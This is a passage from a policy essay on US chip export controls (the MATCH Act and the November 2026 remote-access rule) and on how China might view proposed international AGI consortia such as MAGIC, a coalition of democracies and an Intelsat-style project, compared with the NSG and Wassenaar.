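- Within 150 days, they certify for each ally either that it has adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy has failed. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days.
- If diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department applies American controls to that ally's exports.

The department may lift its controls once the ally adopts equivalent ones. If the ally later weakens them, the department must restore the American controls within 60 days of finding out.

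The bill would give the United States the legal power it lacked in the ASML case, when the machine fell below the 25 per cent threshold for American components. It would cover foreign products with any American content, and products containing chips presumed to have been made with American technology. The countrywide ban would exempt existing plants that companies from outside the countries of concern own and operate. This exemption would probably benefit Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies with chip plants in China.

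The bill's procedure gives Wassenaar no role. The preamble calls a diplomatic agreement the "best and most sustainable path", and the timetable allows time to negotiate one. But the Dutch would be negotiating under a deadline, knowing that American controls would follow if they refused.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual American defence bill, and Sjoerdsma has been trying to get it removed. On 30 November the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies had to be agreed, not imposed. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December, and France backed him.

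These governments object to Washington deciding which machines China can have, but they do not argue that it should have all of them. Šefčovič said that the EU shared the goal of preventing the misuse of advanced technology and had acted on it. The governments also have commercial reasons to object, because the bill covers servicing, and ASML earns about a quarter of its worldwide revenue from servicing and upgrading machines it has already sold.

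They have not succeeded so far. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, and that the MATCH Act is one of three measures in the package. Another would ban sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Negotiators had softened the servicing rule, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December.

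### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that cannot buy the best AI chips have been able to rent computing power from data centres abroad. The United States restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

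An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The bureau decides applications case by case. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

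The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. US-based companies are exempt from this requirement if they meet reporting conditions. The bureau warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on their purchases.

None of those five countries belongs to Wassenaar, so the Arrangement could not have coordinated the rule with them. The United States acted alone, without their agreement. Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore voted for China's UN resolution in 2024, and the rule gives them a more direct reason to complain about technology restrictions than they had then.

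The rule was in force in early December 2026, and the public could comment on it until January. It also formally repealed a January 2025 rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide but which the government never enforced.

### How Beijing has responded

China's foreign ministry objects most consistently to the United States applying its laws abroad. In June 2022, when Washington blacklisted five Chinese companies for supplying Russia, the ministry's spokesman Zhao Lijian demanded an end to "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to protect Chinese companies. The Dutch government now objects to the MATCH Act on similar grounds, although it accepts the need for some controls on chip tools.

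Beijing has also given itself more ways to retaliate, in addition to its controls on critical minerals. In April 2026 it issued supply-chain security regulations that, according to CSIS, bring its export controls and its measures against foreign sanctions into one framework. In autumn 2025, partly because of American pressure, the Netherlands took back control of Nexperia, a maker of simple chips. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

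China is trying to rely less on foreign chipmaking equipment. Since December 2025 it has told chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. This will take time, because Chinese lithography machines meet only about one per cent of the country's needs. Weinstein cites a 2021 study that found Beijing was telling companies to phase out American chips but not Japanese, South Korean, European or Taiwanese ones. Controls by American allies make that distinction less useful to China.

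But Chinese diplomats are still trying to work with the allies. When the Dutch foreign minister visited Beijing on 25 November 2026, the two governments issued a joint declaration on the importance of their export control consultations. The Global Times article on the MATCH Act, published on 3 December, quotes Chinese academics who describe the Europeans as unwilling partners whom Washington expects to share the cost of its rivalry with China. That description is hard to reconcile with the foreign ministry's talk of small cliques.

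### Two readings

Beijing can point to these measures as proof of what it has said since 2019. A serving American official called for a new regime, so the ministry's 2024 claim that "a certain country" had openly expressed such an intention had more support than the opinions of former officials. The MATCH Act would have the allies refuse the same machines to the same countries, as CoCom's members once did. It would be harsher than CoCom in one respect, because a Dutch refusal to follow American policy would lead to American controls on ASML's machines. CoCom could not punish Britain for abandoning the stricter China list in 1957.

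The case that anything like CoCom exists is weaker. No committee today reviews its members' chip sales the way CoCom reviewed its members' exports, and the Dutch have no veto over American sales to China. Vaughan and Feng predicted in 2022 that a revived CoCom would struggle because China was far more important to the allies' trade than the Soviet Union had been, and less of a direct threat to many of them. The European protests against the MATCH Act support that prediction.

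The other reading is that Washington acted outside Wassenaar because the Arrangement could not serve its purpose. The United States wanted allies to refuse sales to one country across a whole industry, and Wassenaar could not have required this even if all 42 members had been willing. Without Russia's veto, the members might well have listed the Dutch machines and the quantum computers, but the entries would still have applied to other destinations, and each member would still have decided for itself whether to sell to China.

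This reading can understate the Arrangement's role in controls on China. Some members probably had China in mind when they added chip technology in 2019, and discussions in Vienna preceded several of the later national controls. A member can use the meetings to prepare a measure that the Arrangement will never adopt.

Even so, the second reading is right about Wassenaar. It contradicts China's 2022 charge at the United Nations that certain countries were turning the existing regimes into a new CoCom. China's later accusation, that Washington wants to rebuild CoCom, is much closer to the truth. Washington does not yet have the allies' agreement, and the MATCH Act is an attempt to proceed without it.

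## Which regime an AGI consortium would resemble to Beijing

Some researchers want several governments to jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, instead of leaving it to rival companies and countries. Such a consortium would have to decide what to do about China. The Chinese government does not appear to have commented on these proposals, so any account of its view is an inference. The best evidence is how it has treated the export control regimes and what it has said and done about international groupings on AI.

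China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) when membership required few concessions. It stayed outside Wassenaar because it was unlikely to be admitted and, later, had less to gain from joining. The two regimes are therefore useful comparisons for an AGI consortium.

### Three designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design. Only one secure facility in the world could legally develop advanced AI. Member states would sign a treaty banning all other training runs above a set size, and the paper suggests a limit of 10^24 operations (the arithmetic steps used to train a model). They would order cloud computing companies to prevent larger runs, check that other members did the same, and lower the limit as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

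The United States and China could lead MAGIC together, with an early promise that every country could take part. The paper suggests a neutral site such as Singapore, which has strong relations with both. Membership would not automatically give a state access to the research. A small group of vetted scientists would do the most advanced work, and the facility would screen findings before sharing them even with members. Members would get the results, probably starting with scientific and medical discoveries. States that refused to sign or broke the rules would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and the equipment for making them.

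The paper does not address whether governments would agree to what it proposes. In its scenario, MAGIC grows out of national bans in the United States and a small group of other countries, so China might first encounter the project as a set of American-led restrictions.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, favours an "entente strategy" pursued by a coalition of democracies. The coalition would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing the supply chain, expanding quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries that supported it. Amodei hopes that even the worst adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same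 offer.

Amodei developed his idea for a coalition of democracies in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He wants members to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, defend one another against hostile uses of AI and reject AI-powered repression at home. He supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would extend American controls to allies' sales of chipmaking machines, and wants other democracies to consider similar measures. Members would remain sovereign, and countries less naturally aligned with the democracies could join if they met the coalition's standards. The members would not run a single AGI project, so the coalition is not strictly a consortium, but it belongs in the comparison because it is an influential plan for how allied governments should handle AGI, from someone whose company competes with Chinese developers.

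The third design copies Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States and a few allies founded Intelsat in 1964 under temporary agreements. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the US share at 40 per cent.

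In January 2026, the research organisation Forethought drew on this history to draft a treaty. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Members would need the project's permission for any of their own training runs above 10^27 operations, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

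Other governments could buy shares and join, and the draft invites China by name. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. China is not a founder either, because Forethought assumes the United States would not accept that. Forethought says many of these details are probably wrong.

### How the designs compare with the two regimes

The entries for the three designs in this table are judgements about how their terms would affect China, not positions that Beijing has taken.

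| Feature | NSG | Wassenaar | MAGIC | Coalition of democracies | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base in a treaty China has accepted | Mostly, the Non-Proliferation Treaty | No | No, but China could help write one | No | No, but the model is a treaty China joined |
| Named adversary | No | No | No | In effect, China | Not in the draft treaty |
| Admission rules China could meet | Yes | Possibly | Yes, if it gave up advanced AI development | Not without political change | Yes, if it limited its own training runs |
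| Vote on the rules | Yes, with a veto | Yes, with a veto | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, without a veto |
| Access to technology for members | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Results, but little of the research | Chips and chipmaking equipment | The right to buy advanced chips |
| Members need something China holds | Yes, control of its nuclear exports | Yes, control of its arms and dual-use exports | Yes, the power to stop Chinese developers | Little | Yes, the same power, and money |

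MAGIC would most resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) if China helped found it. Like the NSG, Intelsat for AGI would be open to China, but it would give the United States more control than it has in either regime. The coalition of democracies is closer to CoCom than to either regime because its members would cooperate to deny technology to rivals, although Amodei does not propose that they review one another's sales.

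The NSG had the advantage that China already belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on favourable terms, when it joined the group. An AGI project would lack this advantage because no comparable AGI treaty exists. MAGIC's founders, who could include China, would have to write one. Under Forethought's plan, by contrast, the allies would first form a group, agree terms with the United States and then invite others, so China would receive a largely finished text.

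Even so, China has joined an organisation on such terms before. The entry for the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists China as a party. In a declaration of 16 August 1977, Beijing called the earlier signatures by Taiwan's government "illegal and null and void". China is still a member of ITSO, the treaty organisation that succeeded Intelsat.

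China's membership of Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for Forethought's design, but Forethought takes its voting rules mainly from Intelsat's early years, when the United States dominated the organisation and China was outside it. China joined under different conditions. By 1977 the United States no longer had a majority of the votes. *Soviet Space Cooperation with Intelsat* reports that any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, could join.

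Amodei's 2026 essay attributes much of the American lead in AI to US controls on chip sales to China and calls for tighter ones. MAGIC does not target a particular country. Its export controls would apply to any state that refused to sign, though in practice they would matter most to a country able to build advanced AI without the project. Forethought's draft treaty is also neutral, but the accompanying explanation tells American readers that the project could get other countries to stop supplying those "not in good standing", and gives China and Russia as possible examples. Wassenaar's founders promised not to direct the group against any state but informally targeted four, so Beijing would have reason to consider the explanation as well as the treaty's text.

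The coalition's admission rules differ most from those of the other two designs. MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would require China to change what its AI developers do, while Amodei's coalition would also require it to change how it governs. Members would need safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons in law enforcement and limits on the bulk analysis of citizens' data. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but China's present government would almost certainly treat these conditions as a demand for political reform.

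Forethought's admission rule is better for China than the consensus rule of the two regimes. Under the draft, excluding a country that is willing to invest and follow the rules is a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes, so no single government could keep China out.

Once inside, however, China would have little power. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. The other eight founders would share 15 per cent, giving the founders 67 per cent in total, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision. If united, they could outvote all other members on everything, including what values to build into the AI and when to release it. Companies could also buy some of the remaining shares, but those shares would carry no votes, which would increase the founders' advantage.

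China's votes would matter when the founders disagreed. If the eight allies divided their 15 per cent equally, each would have a little under 2 per cent, and a single defector would leave the United States short of two-thirds. It would then need support from outside the founding group, and a large shareholder could ask for something in return. This leverage would still be much weaker than the veto China has in the NSG and would have in Wassenaar.

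An AGI project could offer China more technology than the NSG or Wassenaar, neither of which promises to sell its members anything. Members of Intelsat for AGI would receive a share of the profits and could buy advanced AI chips, which American rules now largely keep from Chinese companies. MAGIC would offer scientific results but no chips for independent work on advanced AI, so it would appeal less to a government that wants technological self-reliance. The coalition of democracies would offer its members the most, since they would share chips and the machines for making them, but China is the country least likely to qualify.

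In exchange, China could offer mostly restraint. In 2004 NSG members wanted China to control its nuclear exports. The founders of an AGI project would want it to control its AI developers, because a global limit on training would achieve little if a major AI power ignored it. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) puts the value of China's core AI industries at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, and counts more than 6,200 AI companies. Beijing would therefore have a good deal to offer in negotiations. The coalition of democracies needs less from China because it aims to win the race, although its chipmakers would still depend on some of the minerals whose export China restricts.

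### Where the comparison breaks down

Export control regimes restrict what their members sell. An AGI consortium would also build something, and this makes membership much more demanding.

China kept its nuclear weapons and civilian nuclear industry when it joined the NSG, and could still complete a reactor for Pakistan. To join MAGIC, China would have to stop developing advanced AI everywhere except in a shared facility whose research it might not see. Forethought's higher limit would leave Chinese companies more freedom, and the project could approve larger runs. But China would have to accept inspections to show that models from those runs could not do much to automate AI research. In 1975, Chinese negotiators refused on-site inspection of a single French computer for oil exploration.

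Leaving the consortium would also be harder than leaving the NSG. If China left the NSG, its reactor builders would keep their skills. A country that gave up its own AGI programme and then quarrelled with the consortium might fall years behind, perhaps permanently. Beijing would therefore need to trust the other members more than it has had to in any previous regime.

Staying outside an AGI consortium would also disadvantage China far more than staying outside Wassenaar has, if AGI turned out to be as powerful as its advocates expect. China can copy Wassenaar's public control lists into its law without joining, and it has become a major arms producer without the group's help. It could copy a consortium's published safety rules too, but not the AGI system itself. Forethought proposes encrypting the model and dividing it among the nine founders, so that six would have to agree before anyone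 could use the complete version.

Finally, the regimes tolerate much more ambiguity than an AGI consortium could. The NSG's members never settled whether an old contract covered China's later reactors in Pakistan. If a Chinese developer began a training run above the limit and said that officials had approved it before China joined, the other members would find it hard to wait several years for the dispute to be resolved, since the run might produce a rival AGI. They would probably insist on inspections and penalties from the start.

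China would have more reason to join an AGI consortium than an export control regime, because the technology would be more valuable, but it would also have to give up much more. Its decision to join the NSG is therefore good evidence that China will join a US-backed group that requires few concessions, but weak evidence that it would join one that requires large ones.

### What China says and does about AI groupings

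China's official papers suggest that it would object to a coalition that admitted countries by their form of government. In its 2022 submission to the UN, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained about countries that treat science and technology as a battlefield of "democracy against autocracy" and label others as "tech-autocracy". The ministry wrote this more than two years before Amodei's first essay, but its complaint would apply directly to such a coalition.

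In its November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office applies similar principles to new technologies, including AI. It argues that the UN should play a pivotal role in setting the rules, that every country should take part, and that developing countries should have more influence. It says exclusive rules made by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universally accepted ones or justify punishing other countries. On military uses of AI, it opposes drawing ideological lines and stretching the concept of national security.

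A project founded by the United States and eight of its allies would fail most of these tests. The penalties for states "not in good standing" look particularly bad because the founders would decide which states to penalize and then cut them out of trade in AI. MAGIC would do better if every country could join on equal terms, although states outside it would object to its export controls for the same reason.

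The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains, in December 2025, the month after the white paper. It is probably the existing group closest to the supply-chain part of Amodei's plan. Beijing would presumably see it as another exclusive bloc, though this is an inference from the white paper's general principles, which predate the coalition.

China has also built its own AI organisation, which grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. China proposed a global cooperation body on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government.

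On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, where the organisation has its headquarters. In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. In *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, Stan (2026) lists the signatories besides China as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones. She names none of Forethought's nine proposed founders, though Xinhua reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke in support of the organisation at its launch.

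Five more countries, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November, Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026), a blog post about a foreign ministry briefing, reported that China's legislature had ratified the agreement. A ministry spokesman said that China was taking the lead in ratifying, and that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and on helping poorer countries develop their AI capabilities.

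This body is much less ambitious than an AGI consortium, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it will build advanced AI or stop anyone else from doing so. But it shows that China is willing to bind itself to an AI organisation by treaty, and that it does not object in principle to one powerful country founding and hosting such a body. China would therefore have difficulty objecting to a consortium only because the United States founded it and hosted its headquarters.

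The organisation also gives China an alternative. In 2004 there was no rival nuclear suppliers' group for it to lead. If Washington offered China a minor role in an AGI project today, Beijing could turn it down and still tell developing countries that it supports international cooperation on AI. It could quote Guterres, who said at the launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". A consortium run by nine governments and the companies they hire would be open to that criticism.

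### The case that design could win China over

China's record gives some reason to think it would care more about a consortium's terms than about who proposed it. It joined the NSG and applied to the missile regime after years of criticising such groups, with some American encouragement in both cases. Its hostile statements about exclusive groups therefore do not show that it would reject a good offer from one.

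A consortium could also let China follow its rules before joining, as China did with the NSG, whose control lists it adopted years before it applied. Forethought's "good standing" could allow this. A country would earn this status by keeping its training runs below the limit and not attacking members, for instance through cyberattacks. In return, it would get some profits, the right to buy access to certain models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. China could try the arrangement without submitting to American votes, and apply later if members kept their promises.

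Forethought wants countries outside the project to benefit from it, especially those that might otherwise steal the models or neglect safety in a race to catch up. Its 2025 report adds that including China could reduce the risk of war. An offer made for these reasons would be more credible to Beijing than one that appealed to friendship, because the founders would have a continuing interest in honoring it.

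Several further changes would bring the project closer to the NSG, the most important being to make China a founder, as MAGIC allows. The founders could also cap the American vote at 40 per cent, as Intelsat did in 1973, so that Washington would need other members even for ordinary decisions. A neutral site would help, but finding one has become harder because the American chip rule of November 2026 treats Singapore, MAGIC's suggestion, as a place where advanced chips may leak to others.

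Forethought's technical safeguards would also mean more to China if it were a founder. The leader of each founding country could shut down the project's data centres with a kill switch, partly to stop the United States from seizing them after AGI arrived. China would hold a switch and part of the encrypted model, which would protect it better than a vote because they would not depend on the United States obeying the rules. But China could also use its switch to halt the project in an unrelated dispute, much as Russia has blocked additions to Wassenaar's lists. Members might accept the risk of an outdated control list but refuse to risk losing the most valuable computers in the world.

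All of these changes make the project less attractive to the United States, whose participation Forethought considers essential. Forethought's main argument for Washington to join is that the project would entrench American dominance in AI. The founders can soften that dominance for Beijing's benefit, but removing it would remove this argument.

### The case that Beijing would distrust any US-led project

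The pessimistic view starts from how the plans are presented to American readers. Besides promising American dominance, Forethought suggests that allies could put pressure on Washington by threatening to sell chips, chipmaking machines or even AI models to China instead. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that their country was partly a source of leverage in a negotiation between Washington and its allies. If the allies succeeded and a consortium formed, they would no longer have reason to make the threat, and China would lose those potential suppliers.

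Amodei's essays would make a worse impression. In the 2024 essay he hopes that a lasting lead for democracies in AI could produce an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, so the phrase is unlikely to reassure a government run by a communist party. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the dangers of AI, reports that some people privately call the same strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He thinks it is against American security interests as well. If Chinese officials take such plans to represent American intentions, they might suspect a more moderate consortium of serving the same end.

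The United States has also used its chip controls as leverage in trade talks with Beijing. A Chinese negotiator would have to consider whether a later American administration might use access to the consortium's models in the same way. Forethought's proposal would partly address this worry by requiring two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. But under the proposed vote shares, the United States and its eight allies could reach that threshold by themselves and make those decisions, including whether a country outside the project is in good standing.

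A UN project would avoid some of these problems and better fit China's stated preferences. Forethought concedes that a UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. It prefers a smaller coalition because it expects a UN project to be less feasible, require more concessions to authoritarian countries and be vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. The United States similarly kept Intelsat's early negotiations away from the UN because it feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that developing countries would demand equal votes. The Soviet Union founded its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small, but China today is a far stronger competitor in AI than the Soviet Union was in communications satellites.

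Distrust would probably not rule out every arrangement. China joined Intelsat after long hostility between Beijing and Washington, and it entered the NSG despite recent American sanctions over its missile and chemical exports. Given that record, a limited bargain in which China capped its training runs in return for chips seems possible. Persuading China to give up an independent AGI programme would be much harder, because that would be a far larger concession than any it made to join the NSG.

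The timing of the promised renegotiation adds to the difficulty. Forethought's draft would replace the temporary arrangements no later than five years after AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's European members accepted American control in 1964 partly because they expected, correctly, to be in a stronger position when the talks reopened. China could expect to be in a weaker position if AGI increased the founders' lead. It would then have given up its own programme for a negotiation in which it had much less to offer, so it would have good reason to demand founding status and a veto before signing.
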